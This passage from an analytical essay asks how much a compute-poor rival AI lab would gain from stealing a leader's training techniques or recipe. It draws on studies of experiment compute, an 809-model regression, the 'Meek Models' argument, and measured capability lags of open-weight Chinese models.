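Patel's point about access is more persuasive. A company can guard its training code and still sell millions of outputs from the model that code trained. A rival with a tenth of the compute and a reasonably good base model would probably gain more from those outputs than from most of the individual techniques it could steal, at least until the leader stopped selling the outputs.

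## The experiments behind a recipe: what copying saves and what it does not

A rival that steals a technique makes its next training run more efficient and skips the experiments needed to find the technique. Laboratories find techniques by training many trial models, and much of what they try doesn't work. Experiment compute is the compute they use to find, test and tune techniques. It excludes the final run, which produces the model they release.

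Finding a given technique takes roughly the same amount of experiment compute for any developer. If it takes 5 units, that is half a percent of the budget for a leader with 1,000 units, but 5 percent for a rival with 100. So the saving could matter more to the rival, if the experiments take a lot of compute and copying replaces them.

### The published experiments behind 36 techniques

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much computing power it takes to invent a technique. The study lists 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3, including those carried over from earlier models. For each one, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model for the paper that introduced it, including test versions. Barnett also recorded how fast the hardware was, because some techniques need many chips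 for a short time. The original Transformer experiments ran on a single machine with eight chips.

The table compares some of these totals with the 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP of DeepSeek-V3's final run.

| Technique | Compute for the published experiments (FLOP) | Share of V3's final run |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4.0×10¹⁹ | 0.001% |
| Rotary embeddings | 9.6×10¹⁹ | 0.003% |
| FlashAttention | 6.2×10²⁰ | 0.02% |
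| Chinchilla correction | 1.05×10²³ | 3% |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 1.2×10²³ | 4% |
| Multi-head latent attention | 1.6×10²³ | 5% |
| Predicting several tokens at once | 3.9×10²³ | 12% |

The published experiments for all 36 techniques add up to about 1.5×10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the compute of V3's final training run. That is 3 percent of the compute of a rival that has a tenth of what the largest known run used. The five techniques DeepSeek developed itself account for about 5.4×10²³ FLOP, a sixth of V3's training compute.

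Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations. Most of these are ways of spreading a calculation over many chips without changing the result, so a few training steps are enough to test them. The tests still require many chips, and the largest used hardware about as fast as 480 H100s.

For the other 27, the compute used to develop each new technique grew about 2.5-fold a year. Hardware speed grew 2.1-fold a year, and Barnett summarizes both trends as a doubling every year. If these trends continue, a typical technique in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP to develop. But the compute for frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so the compute needed to invent a technique has shrunk relative to the compute needed to use it.

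Barnett then simulated compute limits by counting how many of the 36 techniques would have stayed within them. A limit of either GPT-2's training compute or eight H100s would have blocked about half, while a limit of 10²³ FLOP would have blocked only seven. Barnett concludes that export controls on chips are unlikely to slow the invention of techniques in rival countries. If so, a rival with a tenth of the leaders' compute could find most techniques itself, and stealing them would save it very little.

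However, Barnett's totals cover only experiments that researchers chose to publish. They leave out failed ideas, early trials, most of the later tests that showed a technique still worked in larger models, and everything that closed companies invented and kept secret. The inventors must have used more compute than the totals show, though researchers with less compute might have managed with smaller experiments.

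### How much laboratories spend on experiments

AI companies' financial accounts suggest that the unpublished part is very large. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public.

| Company | Spending on research and development compute | Share for final runs |
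|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The shares are rough because Denain and Wu estimated the compute behind each released model and converted it into rental costs. One video model makes up about 40 percent of MiniMax's total for final runs, and without its video models the company's share would be about 12 percent. OpenAI's total comes from press reports on documents for investors, which Epoch AI warns are not completely reliable. Some of the remaining money paid for generating training data or for models that the companies never released, rather than for experiments. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the FLOP is probably smaller than their share of the spending.

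Even so, experiments seem to cost far more than final runs. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose to about $9 billion in 2025, although GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

A company that follows the leaders should be able to skip many experiments and put more of its compute into final runs. The share of compute that MiniMax puts into final runs fits this prediction but Z.ai's doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the matter. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI notes that both Chinese companies still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so copying has not removed the cost of experiments.

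This is weak evidence about theft. Neither company is known to have had a leader's complete recipe. They could learn from published papers and rumours, and in MiniMax's case from Claude's answers, but these sources leave many details to work out. A company that saves money on one experiment may also spend it on another. Copying would then help without changing the share.

SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights from Hugging Face, is a better guide to what a known recipe saves. Hugging Face, a company that publishes open models and tools, started from a design like Llama's and a recipe that had worked for its own previous model. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), also from Hugging Face, gives 276,480 chip-hours for the final run and 161,280 for tests, debugging and a restart. The final run therefore took 63 percent of the total, compared with about 10 percent of spending at OpenAI. The comparison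 favors Hugging Face, because its figure covers only the pretraining of one small model and none of the research behind the earlier ones. But even with a recipe its developers knew well, over a third of the compute went to tests, debugging and the restart.

### Techniques that fail small tests

To save compute, labs test ideas on models much smaller than the one they plan to release. For the trillion-weight Kimi K2, Moonshot ran some of its tests on a model with 3 billion weights, half a billion of them active. Hugging Face advises that if something hurts a small model, developers can "confidently" rule it out for a large one.

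Gundlach and colleagues warn that a technique whose gain grows with compute may look unimpressive or even harmful in a small test, so a laboratory that can't run a larger one may never discover how much the technique helps. Just learning that it works could then be more valuable to a rival than all the compute the rival saves on testing.

The imaginary successor to the Transformer from earlier breaks even only at 10²⁴ FLOP. In this example, a leader has 5×10²⁶ FLOP for its final run, a rival has a tenth of that, and each tests the design with 1 percent of its compute.

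| Laboratory | Compute for the test (FLOP) | Gain in the test | Gain in the final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 5×10²⁴ | 1.9 | 11 |
| Rival | 5×10²³ | 0.8 | 4.6 |

The leader sees a clear improvement and adopts the design. The rival's test model is slightly worse than its old model, so the rival drops the idea and misses a 4.6-fold gain. A leaked message from the leader saying the design works in large runs would be enough to change the rival's mind.

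The tip would be less valuable if the design broke even well below 5×10²³ FLOP, because the rival would discover the gain in its own test. The same is true if it broke even above 5×10²⁵ FLOP, because the rival couldn't use it.

A careful rival might also discover the design by testing it at several sizes. At 5×10²¹, 5×10²² and 5×10²³ FLOP, the gains would be 0.13, 0.31 and 0.76, a trend that clearly points to a benefit in a larger run. The three tests together would take about 1 percent of the rival's final-run compute. But without the stolen secret, the rival wouldn't know which idea to pursue, so it would have to run the same tests on every other idea that looked bad, and testing a hundred ideas would take about as much compute as the final run.

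It isn't clear how often real techniques behave like this. The Transformer has by far the largest known gain that grows with compute, but its inventors found it with only eight chips. The Chinchilla correction fits the argument better, since it makes no difference at 10¹⁹ FLOP and DeepMind's experiments used 10,000 times that much compute. DeepSeek's first attempts at reinforcement learning may be another case, since they used small models and barely improved them.

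There is also evidence that an outline of a technique can be enough to reproduce much of its result. When DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, outsiders knew only the outline of its design. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a system that scored 80.3 on a test where AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2, using about half the compute by Epoch AI's estimate. Other companies' quick versions of o1 followed a similar pattern.

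Forethought argues that as laboratories scale up, their tests get larger too, and researchers need less judgement to recognise a technique that favours large runs. Forethought was writing about attempts to hold back new techniques while training runs keep growing, but the same reasoning limits the value of a company's secrets.

In the example, if the rival's compute grows fivefold a year, its 1 percent tests reach the break-even point after five months. After seventeen months, they show the same 1.9-fold gain that convinced the leader. The theft therefore gives the rival a head start of five to seventeen months. If export controls stopped the rival's compute from growing, its tests would stay below the break-even point, and the secret would remain useful until someone published it. The argument from hidden gains is strongest for a rival that has enough compute to use the technique but is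 no longer adding more.

### What a copier has to redo

The optimizer Muon shows how much work may remain once an idea is public. According to *AdaMuon* (2025), developers who tried it in larger models found that some weights grew too large for the 16-bit numbers that stored them. Muon also works only on grids of weights, so Adam had to handle the rest with a separate learning rate. A later version fixed both problems with a small change to the update:

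new W = W − η × (γ × O + λ × W)

γ = 0.2 × √(the larger of m and n)

W is a grid of weights with m rows and n columns, O is the update that Muon computes, and η is the learning rate. The weight decay λ keeps the weights from growing too large. The factor γ makes Muon's steps about as large as Adam's, so both can use the same learning rate.

A thief could copy those two lines easily, but they don't solve the problems that appear at larger sizes. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) warns that in models with a trillion weights, the scores that attention computes from queries and keys can grow without limit. An addition called MuonClip holds them down. *Motif 3* (2026) describes further engineering work to use Muon in a large mixture of experts. Its developers had to divide the calculations among chips without repeating them, fit the optimizer's data into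 memory, and monitor the attention scores without too much extra computation, which they did by checking every ten steps.

Parts that work well in one recipe may also clash in another. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) combined Muon with a normalization method from Olmo 3. The attention scores kept growing, and a few heads came to dominate the rest. To find the cause, the report compared matched versions with AdamW and Muon, changing only the normalization, and concluded that Muon and the normalization method interacted badly. Muon updates the weights of many heads together, while Olmo 3's method limits only their combined size, which lets a few heads grow at the expense of the others. Normalizing each head separately stopped the growth. A thief who added Muon to an existing recipe could run into the same problem and would need similar tests to find the cause.

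Even a laboratory that reuses its own recipe has to check it again. Hugging Face's earlier model had 1.7 billion weights, and going to 3 billion meant "revalidating everything". Its developers ran more than 100 tests but still had to restart the final run after a trillion tokens because the model was doing worse than expected. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) attributes this to a mistake in the code that splits each layer across several chips. Every chip started from the same random seed when each should have had its own. Most of the tests couldn't have exposed the mistake because they used a model with a billion weights, which didn't need to be split. The restart and debugging took 46,080 chip-hours, a sixth as much as the final run.

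A technique that works can look useless with the wrong settings. Gundlach and colleagues found it almost impossible to scale up a Transformer trained with plain gradient descent when each step used more than 128 examples, but another team later found settings that brought the method close to Adam's results. Measuring how much a change helps can also take many runs. For one refinement to Muon, *Tune the Baseline First* reports 81 completed runs, all on models with at most 15 million active weights.

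Adapting a technique to different chips takes more work. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and links, so Denain and Wu assume that companies got only 15 to 35 percent of its peak speed in pretraining. A run at 15 percent takes 2.3 times as many chip-hours as the same run at 35 percent. Poorly adapted code could therefore cancel a technique's twofold gain.

Then the rival has to train the model. SmolLM3's final run took 30 days and V3's about 57, while Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's took 90 to 165. If frontier compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the leaders' compute grows by half during a three-month run. If the rival also needs three months to adapt the recipe, the leaders will have more than twice the compute they had at the time of the theft when it releases its model.

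### A budget with and without the stolen recipe

Suppose a leader has 1,000 units of compute for research and training, and a rival has 100. The leader spends 900 on experiments and 100 on its final run, roughly OpenAI's split, and its techniques give a threefold gain over a public recipe. The rival spends 80 on experiments, which yield a 1.5-fold gain, and 20 on its final run. For simplicity, each gain is the same at both scales.

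In the second row of the table, the rival steals one technique with a gain of 1.2 and saves 5 units of testing. In the last two rows, it steals the complete recipe and spends 37 units adapting and checking it, the same share as Hugging Face. It can use the 43 units it saves for a larger final run or for its own research, which adds a further gain of 1.2 in this example.

| What the rival does | Experiments and adaptation | Final run | Gain from techniques | Effective compute | Leader's advantage |
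|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steals nothing | 80 | 20 | 1.5 | 30 | 10 |
| Steals one technique | 75 | 25 | 1.8 | 45 | 6.7 |
| Steals the recipe, enlarges its final run | 37 | 63 | 3 | 189 | 1.6 |
| Steals the recipe, does more research | 80 | 20 | 3.6 | 72 | 4.2 |

With the complete recipe, the rival can skip experiments and use that compute for a larger final run. Its effective compute rises from 30 to 189, or 6.3-fold. The better techniques account for a factor of 2 and the larger run for a factor of 3.15, so the rival gains more from skipping experiments than from the techniques. A single stolen technique saves it very little because it still has to find the rest of the recipe.

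These numbers are invented, and the third row is optimistic. Checking a recipe for a very large model probably takes more compute than it did for SmolLM3. If it took 60 units, the leader's advantage would be 2.5 instead of 1.6. The rival also needs enough chips linked together for the larger run, but can run small experiments on scattered ones. If the gain grew with compute, the rival would get less than a threefold improvement.

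The leader's advantage over the rival in the third row is only 1.6, partly because the leader spends just a tenth of its compute on the final run. If it spent 63 percent, as that rival does, its advantage would return to tenfold. It has chosen to look for better techniques instead, and if its next round of experiments doubles its efficiency, its advantage will grow to 3.2. The rival has given up its own research to narrow the gap, so it would need to steal again to keep up.

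## Evidence from 809 models: compute decides the frontier, technique matters below it

The budget example assumed that the leader's techniques were twice as good as the rival's. Companies don't publish such figures, but statistics can give a rough estimate. If two companies train models with the same compute in the same year and one company's models keep scoring higher, that company probably knows a technique the other doesn't. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) applied this idea to 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

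Their main measure is MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten possible answers per question. They adjusted the scores so that pure guessing earns zero. Most scores come from a public leaderboard that Hugging Face ran. They estimated each model's training compute by multiplying its number of weights by its number of training tokens and by six.

### How the regression separates the causes

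A regression fits a formula to data to estimate how much each factor contributes. This one has the form

log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The odds are the score divided by 100 percent minus the score, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. This scale suits test scores because a model at 95 percent has much less room to improve than a model at 50 percent. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which raises a score of 30 percent to 49 percent but a score of 85 percent only to 93 percent.

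The period effect is the average improvement over time, across all developers, in models with equal compute. The developer effect is how much better one company's models perform than those of small developers with the same compute in the same period. The model effect is whatever remains, which can come from a lucky training run, a model's special purpose or an error in the data.

An effect's compute-equivalent gain is 10 raised to the power of the effect divided by 0.79. The shared gain between the first and last periods was 7.5-fold. Developer effects ranged from 2.3-fold for DeepSeek to about 61-fold for Microsoft and Nvidia. Even among models from the same developer in the same period, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

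Compute accounts for 32 percent of the variation in scores across all models, developer effects for 14 percent, and model effects for 47 percent.

### One gain seen from two ends

Mertens and colleagues used the regression to explain why the best score rose and why the compute needed for a modest score fell. The table gives the contributions in log-odds.

| | Best model | Smallest model from a major developer to reach 15 percent |
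|---|---|---|
| First and last model | Llama 2 70B, GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2, Minitron 4B |
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Compute (FLOP) | 8×10²³ to 4×10²⁷ | 1.3×10²³ to 2.5×10²¹ |
| Compute's contribution | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer effect | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Model effect | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Shared progress adds 0.7 in both columns. At the frontier, that is small compared with the effect of a 5,000-fold increase in compute, which alone accounts for more than the whole improvement. When the score stays nearly fixed, the same 0.7, together with the developer effect, allows a 50-fold cut in compute. With small developers included, the cut is close to 8,000-fold.

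The same dataset can support both sides of the argument about stolen techniques. Technique adds little to what compute provides at the frontier (the performance effect), but the compute needed to reach a known capability falls by a factor of 50 (the access effect). The regression doesn't show that techniques work better in small models, because it gives each technique the same multiplier at every scale.

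The best-known result, that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of frontier performance, depends on the baseline. The percentage is compute's share of the performance gap between a top model and a hypothetical small one trained with about 10¹⁸ FLOP, a figure implied by the published coefficients. Measured this way, compute's share was 77 percent for Llama 2 and 88 percent for GPT-4.5. With a baseline of 10²³ FLOP, those shares would fall to about 34 and 78 percent.

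The coefficients are more useful than the shares for estimating how a rival would perform. If a leader scores 85 percent, a rival with the same techniques and a tenth of the compute should score about 72. Without the 7.5-fold shared gain, the rival would score about 56. In this example, obtaining the techniques behind that gain raises the rival's score by 16 points, but it remains 13 points behind the leader because it has less compute.

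### How the study counts compute

The figure of 4×10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5 is almost certainly too high. OpenAI never published the model's size, so the study relies on an estimate from the analyst Alan D. Thompson (2026; not the study's co-author Neil Thompson). When his table gives 2 trillion weights, the real range is roughly 1 to 3 trillion. Token counts are based on the estimated size, so an error in size tends to affect the compute estimate twice, once directly and once through the tokens. The method also uses jumps in benchmark scores, including MMLU-Pro, as evidence of a model's size, which is partly circular and makes compute look like a better predictor of scores than it is. The method did get Grok-3's size right months before xAI disclosed it.

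Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Even the top of both ranges gives only 1.4×10²⁷ FLOP at the chips' full theoretical speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second each, and real runs reach less than half that speed. At a more plausible 4×10²⁶ FLOP, compute's contribution falls from 2.9 to 2.1. That is still most of the total change of 2.5, so the finding holds.

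The result is less secure if the slope is lower for large models. When Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' 122 models into halves, a tenfold increase in compute added 1.10 to the log-odds in the smaller half and only 0.47 in the larger. At that lower slope and the corrected compute, compute would explain about half of the improvement from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5. Errors in the compute estimates for closed models tend to flatten the slope, so the true share is probably in between.

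To check that guesses about closed models weren't driving the result, the team removed all 16 models with estimates from Thompson's table. The best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, scoring 73.2 percent, and they still concluded that compute dominated. But they recorded V3 at 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP, which counts all its weights instead of only those active for each token. Its training took about 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP, an eighteenth as much.

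With the correct figure, compute grew only fourfold between Llama 2 and V3, instead of about 70-fold. At the regression's slope, that explains 0.5 of a 1.8 increase in log-odds. Explaining the rest would require a roughly 55-fold efficiency gain from all other sources, including V3's design, better data and training on R1's outputs. So in the study's own example, technique and data raised the best score among models with known compute more than compute did. The overcount may also explain why DeepSeek, known for its efficiency, has the smallest developer effect of the ten major developers.

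The 50-fold saving at the other end also depends on what is counted. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas et al., 2024) describes how Nvidia made Minitron 4B. Nvidia started with a model of 15.6 billion weights that it had already trained on 8 trillion tokens. It ran about a thousand text samples through the model to see which parts were most active and cut the least important ones. It then trained the smaller model on 94 billion tokens to imitate the original's probabilities.

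Starting from a trained model makes a large difference. In one test, a model cut down to about 8 billion weights reached a loss of 2.06 after 1.8 billion tokens of retraining, while a new model of that size saw its loss fall only to 3.95. Mertens and colleagues' compute figure for Minitron 4B matches the retraining alone. Training the original model took about 300 times as much compute as the retraining, and six times as much as training Flan-UL2, the model at the start of the 50-fold decline. Muralidharan and colleagues report that each extra model needed up to 40 times fewer tokens, but the compute for the whole family of three, including the original, fell only 1.8-fold.

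As with other kinds of distillation, a rival needs someone else's finished original model to get the larger saving, so a stolen description of the pruning method would not be enough. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models from its data because it is meant to relate capability to the compute used in a model's own final training run.

The 8,000-fold figure is harder to assess because Mertens and colleagues don't name the models behind it. If the starting point was also Flan-UL2, the last model used about 1.6×10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly a hundredth of what GPT-2 used. Distillation, training aimed at the test or a mistake in the records seems more likely than a technique that good. The threshold is also low, since a score of 15 percent after the adjustment for guessing means answering fewer than one question in four correctly.

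### What a developer effect contains

Mertens and colleagues call the developer effect a company's "secret sauce", which they define to include datasets, teacher models and skilled engineering as well as techniques. Microsoft's small Phi models, for example, learned partly from text that larger models had written. A thief who took Microsoft's training code without that text would get only part of the 61-fold advantage. Nvidia's equally large effect may come in large part from pruned models like Minitron.

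The estimates are least certain for the companies whose techniques a thief would most want. OpenAI's estimated advantage over small developers is about 10-fold, but the 95 percent range runs from 0.2 to about 550, even before allowing for uncertainty in the slope. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are similarly uncertain. The study includes few models from these companies, and most of their compute figures are guesses. The clear evidence of proprietary advantages comes from companies such as Microsoft, Nvidia, Google and Alibaba, and most of their models in the data are small and free to download.

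The 809 models also provide fewer than 809 independent pieces of evidence, because many are adapted versions of other models. On the leaderboard, 211 base models account for 770 models. Each adapted version is assigned its base model's compute, which means much of the variation reflects what people did to a finished model.

MMLU-Pro mostly tests knowledge, which technique has less room to improve than some other skills. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used the same leaderboard and about 2,000 models they tested themselves. For each level of compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2 percent of models exceed. This limit hardly moved on MMLU-Pro between mid-2024 and early 2025, but it kept rising on difficult mathematics. Ordinary pretrained models were already close to the limit on MMLU-Pro but far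 below it in mathematics, where later training makes a larger difference.

The regression shows the same pattern on MMLU-Pro, where the whole 7.5-fold shared gain had appeared by the end of the second period, in June 2024. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis on mathematics, the shared gain rose to 11-fold and the spread between models of one developer to 186-fold, but compute remained the largest factor at the frontier.

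A high MMLU-Pro score doesn't guarantee a better model for other work, either. GPT-4.5 had the best score in the sample, yet Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, according to the news site Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

Mertens and colleagues also excluded ten reasoning models, including o1, because their scores depend on compute spent while answering. They report that adding these models back makes frontier progress depend less on compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 on useful tasks such as coding and search, probably with less training compute. Most of the best models from the two and a half years after GPT-4's release used less than three times its training compute. Epoch AI expected this to be temporary, since laboratories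 were rapidly scaling up the new kind of training behind reasoning models and would soon have to raise total compute again.

### Whether a secret would transfer

Even a perfectly measured developer effect would not show what a thief could gain. The regression gives each company one number for the two and a half years, and doesn't compare a company before and after it obtains another's technique. An advantage that depends on people who have worked together for years could produce the same number as one that can be explained in an email. The 41-fold spread within companies is a reason to doubt that a thief would get the same advantage, since developers apparently can't, or don't try to, make all their own models equally efficient. But part of the spread must come from differences in purpose, because a model built for programming will do badly on a general exam.

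The regression also doesn't settle whether a technique's gain changes with compute. Mertens and colleagues tested whether the slope became steeper over time, as it should if new techniques favour large runs. It rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last. If the rise is real, the gain grows by a factor of 1.8 for each tenfold increase in compute, but the estimates are so uncertain that the slope may not have changed at all. The result doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues, who attribute most of the growing gains to the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. Both were public before the sample begins.

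The split by model size is another hint of growing gains. Shared progress is about 51-fold for the larger half of the major developers' models and 1.7-fold for the smaller half. But the slope is flatter for large models, so the same improvement in score converts into much more compute, which inflates the 51-fold figure. The difference is weak evidence, because each half has only 61 models and the larger half includes many guesses.

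### The "Meek Models" argument

Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without superior access to compute. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025), another MIT paper co-authored by Neil Thompson, argues that even a rapidly growing compute advantage will eventually bring very little benefit. It compares a leader whose spending keeps growing with a "meek" developer whose budget never changes.

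Both start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP. Hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and techniques by 2.8, and both developers get these improvements at once. The leader also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 a year. By the Chinchilla formula, the removable loss starts at 0.85 and falls with effective compute to the power of −0.155, so the gap after t years is

gap in loss = 0.85 × (3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

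The 3.9 is the meek developer's yearly growth in effective compute, 1.4 × 2.8, and the 14 is the leader's, which also includes growth in its spending. At first the leader pulls ahead. Later it has so little removable loss left that more compute hardly helps, while the meek developer is still improving. With these numbers the gap peaks at 0.20 after 3.3 years, although Murray gives roughly five years in *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems*. After ten years the leader is spending over 300,000 times as much as the meek developer, and the gap has fallen to 0.09.

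A gap in loss is hard to interpret, so Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson also calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which model predicts it better. The observer would need about 13 tokens at a gap of 0.20 and about 30 at a gap of 0.09. The models are becoming harder to tell apart, but the observer still needs only a sentence or two, though a human reader would need far more.

The argument assumes that the scaling law holds well beyond the tested range, that both models learn from the same kind of text, and that a technique gives the same gain at every scale. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson are unsure whether the argument applies to models trained with reinforcement learning or on their own output, because such models can go beyond imitating human text. They also make an exception for competition, where a small advantage can decide who wins.

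Their evidence from real models is mixed. The best models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens have quickly approached the best models overall on MMLU-Pro. But those are prices for using a model, and companies with huge training budgets make many of the cheap ones. When the team compared models by number of weights, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing. Their formula puts the peak for models with 7 billion weights at around 2027, so the prediction hasn't yet had a fair test.

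A rival that always has a tenth of the leader's compute is in a better position than the meek developer. The gap between its loss and the leader's shrinks from the start, halving each time effective compute grows 90-fold. If compute grows fivefold and techniques improve 2.8-fold each year, the gap halves about every twenty months.

The regression is compatible with this if the gap is measured in scores. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute is always 0.79 behind in log-odds, so it scores 31 percent when the leader scores 50, and 96 percent when the leader scores 98. In log-odds, however, that gap stays the same, and for the meek developer it keeps growing.

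The two papers conflict over who gets the techniques. "Meek Models" assumes that every developer has them at once, while the regression shows large differences between developers. Fogelson and colleagues cite the 809-model study on this point and accept that secrecy could considerably slow how fast low-budget developers catch up. They maintain that, as long as some progress is shared, these developers still catch up in the long run on measures with an upper limit.

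The formula roughly shows how much secrecy matters. The last column below shows the case where the leader keeps all its new techniques secret and the meek developer benefits only from better hardware.

| Years | Leader's yearly spending | Gap in loss, techniques shared | Gap in loss, techniques secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| 6 | $2.1 million | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 0.49 |

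Stealing every technique in year six would cut the gap from 0.55 to 0.17, while ten times the budget would cut it only to 0.36. The calculation assumes six years of perfect secrecy, which is unrealistic. It also assumes that the meek developer gets the full benefit of every technique. If the gains grew with compute, a developer still spending $1,000 would recover much less.

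## Laboratories with about a tenth of the compute, 2025 to 2026

The "Meek Models" calculation follows an imaginary developer, but several real companies also have far less compute than the leaders. Most of the strongest are Chinese, and many are open-weight developers, which let anyone download their finished models. These companies can copy published techniques and pick up leaked ones, so their record is the nearest thing to a real-world test of how much techniques help a developer that has less compute than the leaders.

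### The gap in compute

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI outspent them by even more. The gap between the United States and China as a whole is smaller, at a little over five to one. The United States has about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI compute and China has 14 percent, according to a Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security.

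Epoch AI also estimates the training compute of individual models, and combines their results on many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5×10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6×10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2×10²⁴ | 146.5 |
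| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8×10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, using about an eleventh of the compute. Grok 4 used 86 times as much compute as K2.5 and scored slightly lower. If ordinary progress in techniques cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2.8 to 10 a year, it would account for a factor of 1.6 to 3 of the difference between K2.5 and GPT-5. The remaining factor of roughly 4 to 7 would need another explanation, such as distillation or an error in the estimate of GPT-5's compute. Epoch AI labels its compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative.

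### The lag in capability

Estimates of how far the rivals trail range from three to ten months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Progress Index, a common scale from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Epoch AI, using its own index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from three months in its earlier analysis.

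Government tests have found longer lags. The UK AI Security Institute found that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched the hacking skills of closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 it had measured a lag of six to ten months, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind across a wider range of skills, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

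*How far behind are open models?* found a longer lag on private benchmarks (eight to ten months) than on public ones (four to six). A developer can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or by accident, so private benchmarks are probably a better guide to general ability.

Converting the lags into effective compute makes them comparable with the gap in spending. If the leaders' training compute grows fivefold a year and techniques improve 2.8-fold a year, the leaders' effective compute grows 14-fold a year, and a lag of m months corresponds to a 14^(m/12)-fold gap. If techniques instead improve tenfold a year, the gap is 50^(m/12)-fold.

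| Measure | Lag in months | Gap if techniques improve 2.8-fold a year | Gap if techniques improve tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Index, December 2026 | 3 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, since January 2026 | 4 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| UK hacking tests, 2026 | 4 to 7 | 2.4 to 4.7 | 3.7 to 9.8 |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 5.8 | 14 |
| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 | 5.8 to 9 | 14 to 26 |

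A rival with a tenth of the compute and exactly the same techniques as the leaders would trail them by about ten and a half months at the slower rate of progress and seven months at the faster. The rivals have therefore made up for a good part of their shortage of compute by the first two measures, but little or none of it by the last two. The conversion is crude because the compute behind the best models has not grown steadily. GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, and slower growth would make every gap in the table smaller.

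### Epoch AI's test for closing the gap

In April 2026 Epoch AI argued that a technique closes the compute gap only if it helps compute-poor laboratories more than compute-rich ones. If both get the same gain, a tenfold gap stays tenfold. Epoch considered three ways of becoming more efficient: inventing techniques, copying them, and training on a stronger model's outputs. Of these, only training on a stronger model's outputs clearly helps compute-poor laboratories more.

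Epoch AI grants that a laboratory with little compute has good reason to gamble on an unusual design. A failed training run costs a leader many times more, so leaders may stick to recipes they trust. But leaders can run more experiments, and they gain more from techniques like the Transformer. They also pay better, with junior researchers earning around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Many of the most important advances, including reasoning models, came from companies with plenty of compute. Epoch AI concludes that leaders may well have the advantage in inventing new techniques.

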